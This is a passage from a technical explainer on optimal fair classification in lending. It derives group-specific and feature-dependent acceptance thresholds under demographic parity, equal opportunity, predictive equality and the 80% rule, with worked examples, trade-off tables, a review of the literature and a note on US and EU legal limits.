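*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024), which concerns systems that pass some cases to a human expert, proves the converse: if a threshold rule meets the limits exactly, every optimal rule that also does so has the same form, except on inputs of total probability zero. A lender with such a threshold rule therefore need only search among threshold rules for the best one.

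To recover the classical lemma, let π be the base rate. The true positive rate is E[fη]/π and the false positive rate is E[f(1 − η)]/(1 − π), so the rule is to accept when

η/π > k(1 − η)/(1 − π).

By Bayes' rule, the ratio of η/π to (1 − η)/(1 − π) is exactly p₁(x)/p₀(x). Solving for η turns the cut on the likelihood ratio into a cut on the class probability:

η > kπ / (kπ + 1 − π).

With a threshold of 1/2, the lender in the example accepts 65% of repayers and 17.9% of defaulters. If it may accept at most 10% of defaulters, it must raise the threshold to about 0.608, and it then accepts 51% of repayers. The corresponding k is 2.18, so an accepted applicant's features must be at least 2.18 times as common among repayers as among defaulters.

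A lender would also choose a threshold of 0.608 if a default were 1.55 times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, note that when the distribution is known, each cap on one error rate matches one set of relative costs, but the cap alone does not reveal them. They prefer caps because specific costs are hard to justify, whereas policy can guide the choice of a maximum error rate, and they report that several loan companies already work this way. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) writes the ordinary error rate as a weighted sum of the two error rates. It is not a neutral alternative, because the weights are the shares of negatives and positives in the population, which have nothing to do with how harmful each mistake is.

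Still, a drawback of a fixed cap is that its implied costs change when the applicants change, perhaps without the lender noticing. In the example, if all applicants resembled group 1, the 10% cap would imply that a default is 2.16 times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. If they all resembled group 0, it would imply that a default is 1.15 times as bad.

Researchers were late to apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to fair classification. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had proved that the best rules under several exact fairness criteria use a threshold for each group, but they did not give the thresholds. Menon and Williamson gave thresholds that depended on a trade-off parameter with no explicit link to the tolerance δ. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, used the Neyman–Pearson argument to derive the thresholds from δ.

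### Which limits are linear

The argument needs a weight w that does not depend on the rule f. Some limits that look like ratios satisfy this condition after a rearrangement. The 80% rule is one of them. If group 1 has the higher acceptance rate, moving both rates to one side gives

0.8 P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) ≤ 0,

which is linear. Menon and Williamson prove an equivalence of this kind and stress that it applies to the constraint, not to the ratio itself. A lender that put a price directly on the ratio could no longer decide each case separately.

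A minimum standard for the loan book works the same way. Suppose at least 80% of accepted applicants must be repayers. This means E[fη] ≥ 0.8 E[f], or

E[f(0.8 − η)] ≤ 0.

Here the weight 0.8 − η contains the class probability. Zeng and colleagues call a disparity measure bilinear if its weight has the form w = sη + b, with s and b constant within each group. Putting this weight into the rule and solving for η gives

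η > (1 + λb) / (2 − λs),

provided that 2 − λs is positive. So the rule still compares η with a constant in each group. With s = −1 and b = 0.8, the threshold climbs from 1/2 towards 0.8 as λ grows. In the example population, 72% of those accepted at the threshold 1/2 are repayers, and reaching 80% takes a threshold of about 0.633. That is almost the same rule as under the capacity limit, yet λ is now about 1.59 instead of 0.268, because it is the price of a different quantity. The size of a multiplier means little unless one knows what it multiplies.

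Predictive parity, by contrast, requires the share of repayers among approved applicants to be equal across groups, rather than equal to a fixed number such as 0.8. The denominators of both groups' shares depend on f, so the constraint is not linear in f.

With several linear constraints, the sum λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + … replaces λw in the threshold. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2026) applies this to people who belong to several protected categories at once, such as a sex and a race. The optimal threshold then depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities that a person belongs to each relevant group.

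### Why a suitable price exists

The comparison proof shows that a threshold rule is optimal if it meets the limit exactly, but not that some λ produces such a rule. In many optimisation problems no λ does, usually because something in the problem is not convex. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a curve is convex if it never rises above the straight line between two of its points.) The 0–1 loss seems to be an example. As the parameters of a scoring model vary, the loss jumps between 0 and 1 whenever a score crosses the threshold, so it is far from convex in those parameters.

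The unknown in the derivation is the rule f, not the parameters of a model. A lender could toss a weighted coin for each applicant, applying rule f₁ with probability p and rule f₂ otherwise. This gives the randomised rule pf₁ + (1 − p)f₂, and its error rate R(f) and constrained quantity E[fw] are the same weighted averages of the values for f₁ and f₂. If every possible rule is plotted as a point, with E[fw] on the horizontal axis and R(f) on the vertical, any point on the line segment between two rules also corresponds to a rule, so the points form a convex region. At each point along the region's lower edge, except its two ends, a straight line touches the region from below. If the line has slope −λ, the rule at that point minimises R(f) + λE[fw].

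Any multiplier λ ≥ 0 also gives a lower bound on the error rate of every rule within the limit. Such a rule has λ(E[fw] − δ) ≤ 0, so its error rate is at least its Lagrangian, which is at least the minimum of the Lagrangian over all rules. For the capacity limit, λ = 0.5 gives a minimum of 25.5%, so no rule that accepts at most a quarter of applicants can have a lower error rate. The largest such bound, 26.6%, comes from λ = 0.268 and equals the error rate of the threshold rule. This equality between the largest bound and the lowest error rate within the limit is called strong duality.

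Without randomised rules, the region can have gaps. If every applicant had the same features and a class probability of 0.7, the lender would accept everyone when λ is below 0.4 and no one when λ is above 0.4, so no value of λ would lead a deterministic rule to accept a quarter of applicants. At λ = 0.4 the lender is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, so it can accept a quarter of them at random.

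The argument also assumes that the classifier can be any decision rule. If a lender uses only one family of models, such as linear scores, mixtures of two models may fall outside that family. Researchers then often replace the 0–1 loss with a convex substitute, as *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* does for both error rates. The optimum of the substitute problem need not be the shifted threshold on η.

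### The trade-off curve

As λ rises, the acceptance threshold rises where w is positive and falls where w is negative, so only applicants with positive weights lose loans and only those with negative weights gain them. Both changes reduce the constrained quantity, E[fw], so it never increases as λ rises. The error rate never falls as λ moves away from zero in either direction. Zeng and colleagues prove both statements and conclude that the lender should use the λ closest to zero that satisfies the limit. If the Bayes classifier already satisfies the limit, that λ is zero.

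The table gives the best rule in the example population for different capacities.

| Largest share accepted | Threshold θ | Multiplier λ | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% or more | 0.500 | 0 | 25.0% |
| 30% | 0.578 | 0.156 | 25.6% |
| 25% | 0.634 | 0.268 | 26.6% |
| 20% | 0.694 | 0.388 | 28.3% |
| 10% | 0.829 | 0.658 | 33.5% |
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 41.7% |

Cutting the capacity from 37.5% to 30% adds 0.6 percentage points of error, while cutting it from 10% to zero adds 8.2 points, because the lender first turns away people whose chance of repaying is close to 50% and turns away those almost certain to repay last.

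The trade-off curve T(δ) gives the lowest error rate under the limit δ. It is convex for every linear constraint because a coin toss can mix any two rules. If the lender tosses a fair coin to choose between the best rules for 10% and 30%, it accepts 20% of applicants, with an error rate halfway between 33.5% and 25.6%, or 29.5%. The best rule for a capacity of 20% can do no worse, and its error rate is 28.3%. The same reasoning applies to any two points on the curve.

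The slope follows from two comparisons. Take limits δ₁ < δ₂ with multipliers λ₁ and λ₂. The best rule for δ₁ minimises R(f) + λ₁E[fw], so its total cannot exceed that of the best rule for δ₂:

T(δ₁) + λ₁δ₁ ≤ T(δ₂) + λ₁δ₂.

Exchanging the roles of the two rules gives a second inequality, and together they yield

λ₂(δ₂ − δ₁) ≤ T(δ₁) − T(δ₂) ≤ λ₁(δ₂ − δ₁).

For example, when the capacity grows from 25% to 26%, the multiplier falls from 0.268 to 0.245. The extra percentage point of capacity must therefore reduce error by between 0.245 and 0.268 percentage points, and the actual reduction is 0.256. Where λ varies continuously with δ, the bounds meet as the two limits approach each other, so the slope of the curve is −λ. Under a capacity limit, the curve has a straight stretch if many applicants share one class probability, and one multiplier then fits a range of limits. If there is a gap between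 applicants' class probabilities, the curve has a corner, and a range of multipliers fits the same limit.

For fairness, convexity means that each further reduction in disparity of the same size lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Zeng and colleagues draw this conclusion for all linear disparity measures. It applies to the best possible rules under the true probabilities, and a curve measured on a data set with trained models need not follow this pattern. Convexity also doesn't determine the size of the accuracy loss, which depends on how many people have class probabilities near the threshold.

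Sharma and colleagues prove that every classifier on the fairness trade-off curve minimises the penalised error for some λ, and that only a limited range of λ needs checking. In the capacity example, the range ends at λ = 1, where the threshold reaches 1 and the lender accepts nobody. For demographic parity, it ends at the population share of the larger group, which is 1/2 in the example. At that value of λ, the thresholds have reached 1 in one group and 0 in the other. Because the disparity never increases with λ, a computer can find the right λ by repeatedly halving this range.

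## Group fairness when the classifier may use the group

A capacity limit adds the same penalty to every acceptance, so it shifts one common threshold. A limit on the gap between two groups penalises acceptances in the favoured group and rewards acceptances in the other, so a lender that may use group membership applies a different threshold to each group. Both thresholds follow from the last section's rule, 2η − 1 > λw, with the weight w determined by the fairness criterion.

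### Demographic parity

Write p_a = P(A = a) for the share of the population in group a. A group's acceptance rate is the share of the population that is in the group and accepted, divided by p_a, which gives the weights stated earlier: 1/p_1 in group 1 and −1/p_0 in group 0. In one formula,

w(x,a) = (2a − 1)/p_a.

Putting this weight into the rule and solving for η gives the thresholds

θ_a = 1/2 + (2a − 1)λ/(2p_a),

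or, for the two groups separately, θ_1 = 1/2 + λ/(2p_1) and θ_0 = 1/2 − λ/(2p_0).

The multiplier λ adds a constant to the threshold because each acceptance raises the group's acceptance rate by the same amount, whether the applicant's class probability is 0.9 or 0.1.

The shift depends on group size because one acceptance changes a small group's acceptance rate more than a large group's. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are in group 0 and the rest are in group 1, accepting one more applicant from group 0 raises that group's rate by 1 percentage point, while refusing one more from group 1 lowers that group's rate by only 0.11 points. The lender therefore moves group 0's threshold nine times as far as group 1's. Menon and Williamson give the shifts as λp_0 for group 1 and λp_1 for group 0, which are the shifts above with a rescaled λ.

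Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, restrict λ to values between minus and plus the smaller group's share. This range is narrower than the one Sharma and colleagues search, but it suffices because the smaller group's threshold reaches 0 or 1 when λ equals that group's share. The lender then accepts all of the group or none of it, so the original gap cannot persist.

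The corollary for demographic parity in Zeng and colleagues' 2024 preprint on linear disparity constraints mistakenly omits the 2 from the denominator, although the general theorem just before it implies the factor. Their 2022 report and the minimax paper both have 2p_a. In the example population, using the corollary as printed would turn a 25-point gap in favour of group 1 into a 28-point gap in favour of group 0.

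### The example population under demographic parity

With two groups of equal size, the thresholds are 1/2 + λ and 1/2 − λ. The lender accepts a share 1 − θ of group 1 and (1 − θ)² of group 0, so the rates are equal when

1/2 − λ = (1/2 + λ)², or λ² + 2λ − 1/4 = 0.

The positive solution is λ = √1.25 − 1, or about 0.118. The thresholds are 0.618 in group 1 and 0.382 in group 0. The lender accepts 38.2% of each group, and the error rate rises from 25.0% to 26.5%. The lender now rejects applicants from group 1 with class probabilities between 0.5 and 0.618, and accepts applicants from group 0 with class probabilities between 0.382 and 0.5.

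Many other pairs of thresholds also equalise the acceptance rates. The lender could keep 1/2 for group 1 and lower group 0's threshold to 0.293, which accepts half of each group with an error rate of 27.7%. It could instead keep 1/2 for group 0 and raise group 1's threshold to 0.75, which accepts a quarter of each group with an error rate of 28.1%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues split the problem in two. For any common acceptance rate, the best choice is to accept the most promising applicants in each group up to that rate, so only the rate is left to choose.

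A small experiment shows how the multiplier settles on the rate. Suppose the lender raises both acceptance rates by the same tiny amount ε. The gap does not change. The newly accepted members of group a make up p_a ε of the population, and each adds 1 − 2θ_a to the expected number of errors. If the total were negative, the lender would want to accept more people in both groups, and if it were positive, fewer. At the optimum it is therefore zero, which means

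p_1θ_1 + p_0θ_0 = 1/2.

The constraint does not change the average threshold, weighted by group size. With unequal error costs, that average equals the cost parameter c. The public lender with c = 0.2 would set thresholds of 0.260 and 0.140 and accept 74% of each group.

If group 0 made up a tenth of the population, exact parity would need thresholds of 0.521 and 0.308, and the lender would accept 47.9% of both groups. The overall error rate would rise by half a percentage point, to 25.5%, but within group 0 it would rise to 29.6%. If group 0 made up nine tenths, the thresholds would be 0.724 and 0.475, and the lender would accept 27.6% of both groups. The two distributions of class probability are the same in both cases, so the difference in acceptance rates comes entirely from the group sizes.

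With a tolerance δ, the equation for the example becomes λ² + 2λ − 1/4 + δ = 0.

| Largest gap δ | Multiplier λ | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 | Accepted, groups 1 and 0 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50.0%, 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.572 | 0.428 | 42.8%, 32.8% | 25.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.595 | 0.405 | 40.5%, 35.5% | 26.0% |
| 0 | 0.118 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 38.2%, 38.2% | 26.5% |

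Reducing the gap from 25 to 12.5 points adds about 0.4 percentage points of error, and removing the rest adds another 1.1.

### Equal opportunity and predictive equality

For equal opportunity, an acceptance counts only if the applicant would repay. Let r_a = P(A = a, Y = 1) be the share of the population made up of repayers in group a. Accepting an applicant with class probability η adds a repayer with probability η, so the weight is

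w(x,a) = (2a − 1)η/r_a.

The class probability now appears on both sides of the rule. Collecting the terms gives

η × [1 − (2a − 1)λ/(2r_a)] > 1/2,

which is the same as the threshold

θ_a = r_a / (2r_a − (2a − 1)λ).

The constraint therefore rescales the class probability instead of adding to the threshold. When λ is positive, the lender multiplies group 1's probabilities by a factor below 1 and group 0's by a factor above 1, then compares each result with 1/2. Menon and Williamson also distinguish the additive correction for demographic parity from the multiplicative one for equal opportunity.

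Predictive equality counts an acceptance only if the applicant would default. With d_a = P(A = a, Y = 0), the share of the population made up of defaulters in group a, the weight is (2a − 1)(1 − η)/d_a. The same steps now rescale the probability of default:

(1 − η) × [1 + (2a − 1)λ/(2d_a)] < 1/2,

θ_a = (d_a + (2a − 1)λ) / (2d_a + (2a − 1)λ).

The two criteria are mirror images. If the lender codes default as the positive class, each formula turns into the other.

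Adding and rescaling differ most in how they treat applicants who are almost certain to default or to repay. Under demographic parity, a large enough λ lowers group 0's threshold to zero, and the lender then accepts applicants from that group who are certain to default. Under equal opportunity, accepting an applicant who is almost certain to default adds almost nothing to the true positive rate, so the constraint gives the lender almost no reason to accept that person. In the example population, group 0's threshold under equal opportunity cannot fall below 0.286 for any λ that the lender might need. Under predictive equality, the lender never refuses applicants from group 1 who are certain to repay, however large λ is.

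For the example, r_1 = 1/4 and r_0 = 1/6, so the equal-opportunity thresholds are 1/(2 − 4λ) and 1/(2 + 6λ). The true positive rates are equal when

θ_1² = 3θ_0² − 2θ_0³,

and a numerical search gives λ ≈ 0.081. The lender multiplies class probabilities by 0.838 in group 1 and by 1.242 in group 0, so the thresholds are 0.596 and 0.402. It accepts 64.4% of the repayers in each group, with an error rate of 26.0%.

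For predictive equality, d_1 = 1/4 and d_0 = 1/3. The false positive rates are equal when (2 + 4λ)² = (2 − 3λ)³, which by coincidence also gives λ ≈ 0.081. The thresholds are 0.570 and 0.430.

| Exact constraint | Thresholds | Accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500, 0.500 | 50.0%, 25.0% | 75.0%, 50.0% | 25.0%, 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Predictive equality | 0.570, 0.430 | 43.0%, 32.4% | 67.5%, 60.4% | 18.5%, 18.5% | 25.5% |
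| Equal opportunity | 0.596, 0.402 | 40.4%, 35.7% | 64.4%, 64.4% | 16.3%, 21.3% | 26.0% |
| Demographic parity | 0.618, 0.382 | 38.2%, 38.2% | 61.8%, 67.4% | 14.6%, 23.6% | 26.5% |

Each pair lists the figure for group 1 first. All three constraints raise group 1's threshold and lower group 0's, but by different amounts, and a lender that exactly satisfies one constraint violates the other two. Under demographic parity, repayers in group 0 have a better chance of a loan than repayers in group 1, the reverse of the original gap. The order of the error rates is particular to this population. If the features predicted repayment almost perfectly, equal opportunity and predictive equality would add very little error, while demographic parity would still require the lender to refuse likely repayers or accept likely defaulters.

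Many classifiers, neural networks among them, output a logit, the logarithm of the odds η/(1 − η), and *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) restates the three pairs of thresholds on that scale. Two of them become simpler. The lender accepts when the logit exceeds

−log(1 − (2a − 1)λ/r_a) under equal opportunity, and

log(1 + (2a − 1)λ/d_a) under predictive equality.

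At λ = 0 both are zero, which corresponds to even odds and the old threshold of 1/2.

### Equal error rates

One more criterion limits a single rate per group, and there the shift disappears. Accuracy parity requires the error rate itself to be the same in both groups. Apart from a constant, the weight is (2a − 1)(1 − 2η)/p_a, and the rule becomes

(2η − 1) × [1 + (2a − 1)λ/p_a] > 0.

As long as the bracket is positive, the threshold is 1/2 in both groups for any value of the multiplier, because that threshold gives each group its lowest possible error rate. If those rates are 20% and 25%, the lender can equalise them only by making more mistakes in the first group, and any extra mistakes that raise its rate to 25% satisfy the constraint. The constrained optimum is therefore not unique, and it need not be a threshold rule in that group. With unequal error costs, the multiplier does move the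 thresholds, because the rule that minimises cost no longer minimises the number of errors.

Zeng and colleagues covered accuracy parity in their 2022 report, under the name overall accuracy equality. Yang and colleagues later wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody before them had established the optimal rule for it.

### The 80% rule

The 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is a linear constraint, as the last section showed, although it limits a ratio. Menon and Williamson prove it by a less direct route that says something about the rule's meaning. They treat each decision as a guess about the applicant's group, with acceptance as the guess "group 1". Let s_1 and s_0 be the acceptance rates of the two groups. The guess is wrong for a share 1 − s_1 of group 1 and a share s_0 of group 0. Their first lemma states that the ratio s_0/s_1 is at least τ exactly when

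(1 − c)(1 − s_1) + c s_0 ≥ 1 − c, with c = 1/(1 + τ).

For τ = 0.8, c is 5/9. Multiplying the inequality by 9 gives 4(1 − s_1) + 5s_0 ≥ 4, which simplifies to s_0 ≥ 0.8s_1. The 80% rule therefore sets a minimum weighted error for predicting group membership from the lender's decisions. Since the lemma holds for any distribution, it also covers an 80% rule for true positive rates.

The weights are now 0.8/p_1 in group 1 and −1/p_0 in group 0, and the thresholds are

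θ_1 = 1/2 + 0.8λ/(2p_1) and θ_0 = 1/2 − λ/(2p_0).

In the example population the constraint holds with equality when

0.8(1/2 − 0.8λ) = (1/2 + λ)²,

so λ ≈ 0.087 and the thresholds are 0.569 and 0.413. The lender accepts 43.1% of group 1 and 34.4% of group 0, and its error rate is 25.7%.

These thresholds average 0.491, slightly below 1/2. Raising both acceptance rates by the same amount brings their ratio closer to 1 without changing their difference, so a limit on the ratio favours somewhat lower thresholds. Limiting the difference to 8.6 percentage points, the gap that remains under the 80% rule, would give thresholds of 0.579 and 0.421. The lender would accept fewer people in both groups than under the 80% rule, and the ratio would fall just short of 0.8.

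Hardt and colleagues note that the 80% rule works in one direction only. A lender that accepted 10% of group 1 and 90% of group 0 would pass. To prevent this, Menon and Williamson also apply the ratio to refusals, so that group 0's refusal rate must be at least 0.8 times group 1's. Yang and colleagues instead compare each group's rate with the rate for the whole population. With two equally large groups, a group at 80% of the overall rate has only two thirds of the other group's rate, so an 80% threshold is much weaker under this comparison.

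### More than two groups

Legally protected characteristics often have more than two values. With several groups, exact demographic parity is a set of linear constraints that tie every group's acceptance rate to that of one reference group. Each constraint has its own multiplier, which appears with one sign in its own group and with the opposite sign in the reference group. Zeng and colleagues' 2024 preprint therefore arrives at

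θ_a = 1/2 + t_a/(2p_a), where the numbers t_a sum to zero.

Each group's shift times its size is t_a/2, so the size-weighted shifts sum to zero and the size-weighted average threshold is again 1/2. The argument about raising every rate by ε gives the same result for any number of groups, and also with a tolerance, as long as the constraints limit differences between rates.

The threshold that applicants face depends on which other groups the constraint includes, as well as on the probabilities in their own group. If the example population gains a third group with density 2u, the mirror image of group 0, that group's base rate is 2/3, and the lender accepts 75% of it at a threshold of 1/2. If the three groups are equally large, exact parity needs thresholds of 0.293 for group 0, 0.500 for group 1 and 0.707 for the new group, and the lender accepts half of each. Group 1's threshold therefore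 stays at 1/2, whereas it rose to 0.618 when group 0 was the only other group and would fall to 0.382 if the new group were the only other one.

When people have several protected characteristics, the lender must also decide what counts as a group. Yang and colleagues recommend using every combination, such as each pairing of sex and race. Equal acceptance rates across all combinations imply equal rates for each characteristic separately, but the reverse is not true. If two sexes and two races form four combinations of equal size, a lender could accept all the men of one race, all the women of the other, and nobody else. Both sexes and both races would then have an acceptance rate of 50%, but two of the four combinations would get no loans. The number of combinations grows quickly as characteristics are added, and small groups have large threshold shifts because the formula divides by p_a.

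### Who established the result

Researchers worked out these thresholds over about a decade. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust an existing score to satisfy equal opportunity, using only the score and the group. One threshold per group is enough, and if the score is Bayes-optimal, the adjusted classifier is optimal among those that satisfy equal opportunity. They found the thresholds by optimising over achievable pairs of true and false positive rates, and did not give a formula with a multiplier.

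Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that group thresholds are optimal for demographic parity and predictive equality, and that no essentially different rule does as well. Their proof for predictive equality supposes that a judge detains some low-risk defendants while releasing riskier ones. The judge can then release the low-risk defendants and detain a larger number of high-risk ones without changing the false positive rate. The number of detainees who would not have committed a violent crime stays the same, so all the additional detentions prevent crimes. They also treated a conditional form of demographic parity, which requires equal detention rates only among defendants with, say, the same number of prior convictions. Its optimal thresholds depend on both the group and the number of convictions.

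In a preprint also from 2017, Menon and Williamson added the approximate versions of demographic parity and equal opportunity. Their derivation is for classifiers that may not see the group, and it includes the pair of constant thresholds as a special case. In *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (2019), Chzhen and colleagues gave an explicit optimal rule for exact equal opportunity and described it as a recalibration of the Bayes classifier, which fits the rescaling above. Zeng and colleagues mistakenly credit that paper with demographic parity in the introduction to their 2024 preprint.

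In their 2022 report, Zeng and colleagues derived the thresholds from the tolerance δ, covering demographic parity in the main text and the other criteria in an appendix. They replaced the report in 2024 with a preprint on the general theory of linear constraints, including equalised odds, and published the journal version in 2026 with Kevin Jiang as an additional author. By then, Sharma and colleagues had started from Zeng and colleagues' weights for demographic parity and equal opportunity to make their own estimates of the trade-off curve.

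## Group fairness when the classifier may not use the group

Separate thresholds for each group work only if the lender knows every applicant's group and may act on it. Often one of these conditions fails, for example because a bank has no record of an applicant's ethnicity or the law forbids different cutoffs for different groups. The lender must then apply a single rule f(x) to everybody, although it may still use group data on past applicants to choose that rule. The optimal rule under the fairness constraint still compares the class probability with a threshold, but the threshold now varies with the applicant's features.

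### Legal limits on group thresholds

The clearest ban concerns employment tests in the United States. Section 703(l) of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Congress added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust test scores or "use different cutoff scores" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This bans group thresholds on a test score. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race and sex.

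US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is basing decisions openly on a protected characteristic or intentionally discriminating through a proxy. Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a neutral practice that lacks justification. The two prohibitions can conflict, because an employer whose single cutoff has a large disparate impact is not allowed to fix it by setting a separate cutoff for that group. In April 2025 an executive order made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order did not repeal the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act, so employees can still bring their own suits.

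In the European Union, much of the difficulty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts the processing of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards. The exception does not itself authorise a different threshold for each ethnic group.

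A method can therefore use the group in training but not in decisions. The problem is much harder when the training data does not record the group either, and Zeng and colleagues do not address that case.

### A threshold for each input

Write g(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x) for the probability that an applicant with features x belongs to group 1. A blind rule that accepts this applicant must accept everyone else with the same features, and a share g(x) of them belong to group 1. As Zeng and colleagues prove, demographic parity is therefore still a linear constraint, with the weight

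w(x) = g(x)/p_1 − (1 − g(x))/p_0

= (g(x) − p_1)/(p_1p_0).

The general rule 2η − 1 > λw then gives the threshold

θ(x) = 1/2 + λ(g(x) − p_1)/(2p_1p_0).

When λ is positive, applicants face a threshold above 1/2 if their features make them more likely to belong to group 1 than a random applicant is. The formula is also an average of the two group thresholds from the last section, taken at the same λ:

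θ(x) = g(x)θ_1 + (1 − g(x))θ_0.

If the features reveal the group completely, g(x) is always 0 or 1 and the rule again has a separate threshold for each group. If the features carry no information about the group, g(x) equals p_1 for everybody, so the weight is zero and every blind rule satisfies demographic parity.

Proposition 3 of Menon and Williamson gives the same form for unequal error costs. The lender accepts an applicant when

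η(x) − c − λ(g(x) − c̄) > 0.

Here c̄ is the cost parameter for errors in guessing the group from the decision, as in the treatment of the 80% rule. Setting c̄ = p_1 gives the limit on the difference in acceptance rates, but with λ in different units.

Their Proposition 4 covers equal opportunity, where only repayers count. The relevant group probability is then h(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x, Y = 1), and with base rate π the rule is to accept when

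η(x) × [1 − λ(h(x) − c̄)/π] > c.

The correction again rescales the class probability instead of adding to the threshold, as it does when the lender knows the group. Zeng and colleagues write the weights for the two error-based criteria as

equal opportunity: w(x) = η(x,1)g(x)/r_1 − η(x,0)(1 − g(x))/r_0

predictive equality: w(x) = (1 − η(x,1))g(x)/d_1 − (1 − η(x,0))(1 − g(x))/d_0.

The product η(x,1)g(x) is the probability that the applicant is a repayer from group 1, and the other products are likewise joint probabilities of group and label. The lender needs these probabilities to apply these criteria, and in practice it has to estimate them. For demographic parity, *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* (2021) estimates them with one model for the label and another for the group.

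### The example population with a single feature

Suppose the lender observes only the class probability u of each applicant. At the value u, group 1 has density 1 and group 0 has density 2(1 − u). The groups are equally large, so Bayes' rule gives

g(u) = 1/(1 + 2(1 − u)) = 1/(3 − 2u).

An applicant with u = 1/2 is equally likely to come from either group, and an applicant near u = 1 almost certainly comes from group 1. The threshold under demographic parity becomes

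θ(u) = 1/2 + λ(2u − 1)/(3 − 2u).

The threshold rises with u, the quantity the lender compares with it. At λ = 0.7, an applicant with u = 0.7 faces a threshold of 0.675 and gets the loan, while an applicant with u = 0.9 faces a threshold of 0.967 and is refused. The threshold equals u at u = 0.8 and exceeds it beyond that point, so the best blind rule accepts applicants with u between 0.5 and 0.8 and refuses everyone above 0.8.

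To find the right λ, let b be the upper end of the accepted range. Between 1/2 and b the lender accepts a share b − 1/2 of group 1, and the gap between the groups is

∫ from 1/2 to b of (2u − 1) du = (b − 1/2)².

A tolerance of 0.09 therefore gives b = 0.8. The lender accepts 30% of group 1 and 21% of group 0, with an error rate of 34.5%. A lender allowed to use the group would meet the same tolerance with thresholds of 0.577 and 0.423 and an error rate of 25.6%.

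Under the blind rule, no member of group 0, which has the lower acceptance rate, gains a loan, and the 4% of that group most likely to repay lose theirs. A lender that accepted applicants strictly in order of their repayment probability would do worse still. The better of the two single cutoffs that leave a nine-point gap in acceptance rates is 0.9, which accepts 10% of group 1 and 1% of group 0, with an error rate of 36.7%.

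### Bias scores, and why the best applicants go first

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, rewrite the optimal rule in a way that explains this result. They start from the unconstrained decision for each applicant and ask what happens if the lender reverses it. The reversal changes the gap between the groups by some amount and adds some expected error. The bias score is the first quantity divided by the second. Apart from its sign, which is a matter of convention, it equals

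s(x) = w(x)/(2η(x) − 1).

When λ is positive, the optimal constrained classifier reverses exactly the decisions where s(x) exceeds 1/λ. The lender therefore first reverses the decisions that close the most of the gap per added error.

In the example, the score is 2/(3 − 2u), which rises from 2/3 at u = 0 to 1 at u = 1/2 and 2 at u = 1. Refusing applicants at u = 0.95 closes 1.82 points of the gap for each point of added error. Refusing applicants at u = 0.55 closes 1.05 points, and accepting applicants at u = 0.45 closes 0.95. Changing decisions at the top of the range therefore adds the least error for each point of the gap closed.

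This conflicts with the intuition Chen and colleagues use to introduce the score. They cite evidence that when universities narrow a gender gap in admissions, the applicants who lose out are usually those with borderline abilities, for whom the admission decision is least certain. In the example, reversing a borderline decision adds almost no error, but it also closes almost none of the gap, because borderline applicants are about equally likely to come from either group.

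As the tolerance shrinks, the upper limit b falls towards 1/2. Under exact parity the lender accepts nobody, and its error rate equals the base rate, 41.7%. A short calculation rules out anything better. Accepting a share f(u) of the applicants at each value u changes the error rate by

∫ f(u)(1 − 2u)(3/2 − u) du.

Now write 3/2 − u as 1 − (u − 1/2). The first part of this expression contributes minus the gap in acceptance rates, which is zero under exact parity. What remains is

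∫ 2f(u)(u − 1/2)² du,

which is positive for any rule that accepts a noticeable share of applicants. Accepting everybody also achieves parity, for instance, but has an error rate of 58.3%.

The cost of the constraint also starts abruptly. For tolerances up to 0.25, the lowest blind error rate is

T(δ) = 5/12 − δ + (2/3)δ^(3/2),

so λ jumps from 0 to 1/2 as soon as the limit begins to bind. The first percentage point off the gap costs about half a point of error. For a lender that may use the group it costs almost nothing.

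According to Menon and Williamson, how much a fairness constraint worsens a classifier's performance depends on how closely the class probability aligns with the group probability. Performance falls less when many applicants are above the threshold on one probability and below it on the other. The example has no such applicants. Everyone who is more likely than not to repay is also more likely than not to belong to group 1, so the lender cannot use the features to find members of group 0 who are likely to repay.

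Whether the blind lender has to accept nobody depends on the fairness criterion and the costs. Under exact equal opportunity, it accepts applicants with values between 0.381 and 0.885, which covers 63.9% of the repayers in each group. Its error rate is 32.2%, compared with 26.0% for the group-aware rule. Accepting applicants between 1/2 and 2/3 now lowers the error rate and also narrows the gap between the groups' acceptance rates for repayers, because repayers at those values are more likely to come from group 0 than repayers in general. The public lender, with its cost parameter of 0.2, would achieve exact demographic parity by accepting everybody.

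### What richer features change

A real lender has more than one feature, and some will be related to the group. Suppose the lender also records a yes-or-no trait that matches the applicant's group with a fixed probability and is unrelated to repayment once u is known. The best blind rule then has the following error rates.

| Share of applicants whose trait matches their group | Error at tolerance 0.09 | Error under exact demographic parity |
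|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 34.5% | 41.7% |
| 70% | 27.9% | 31.1% |
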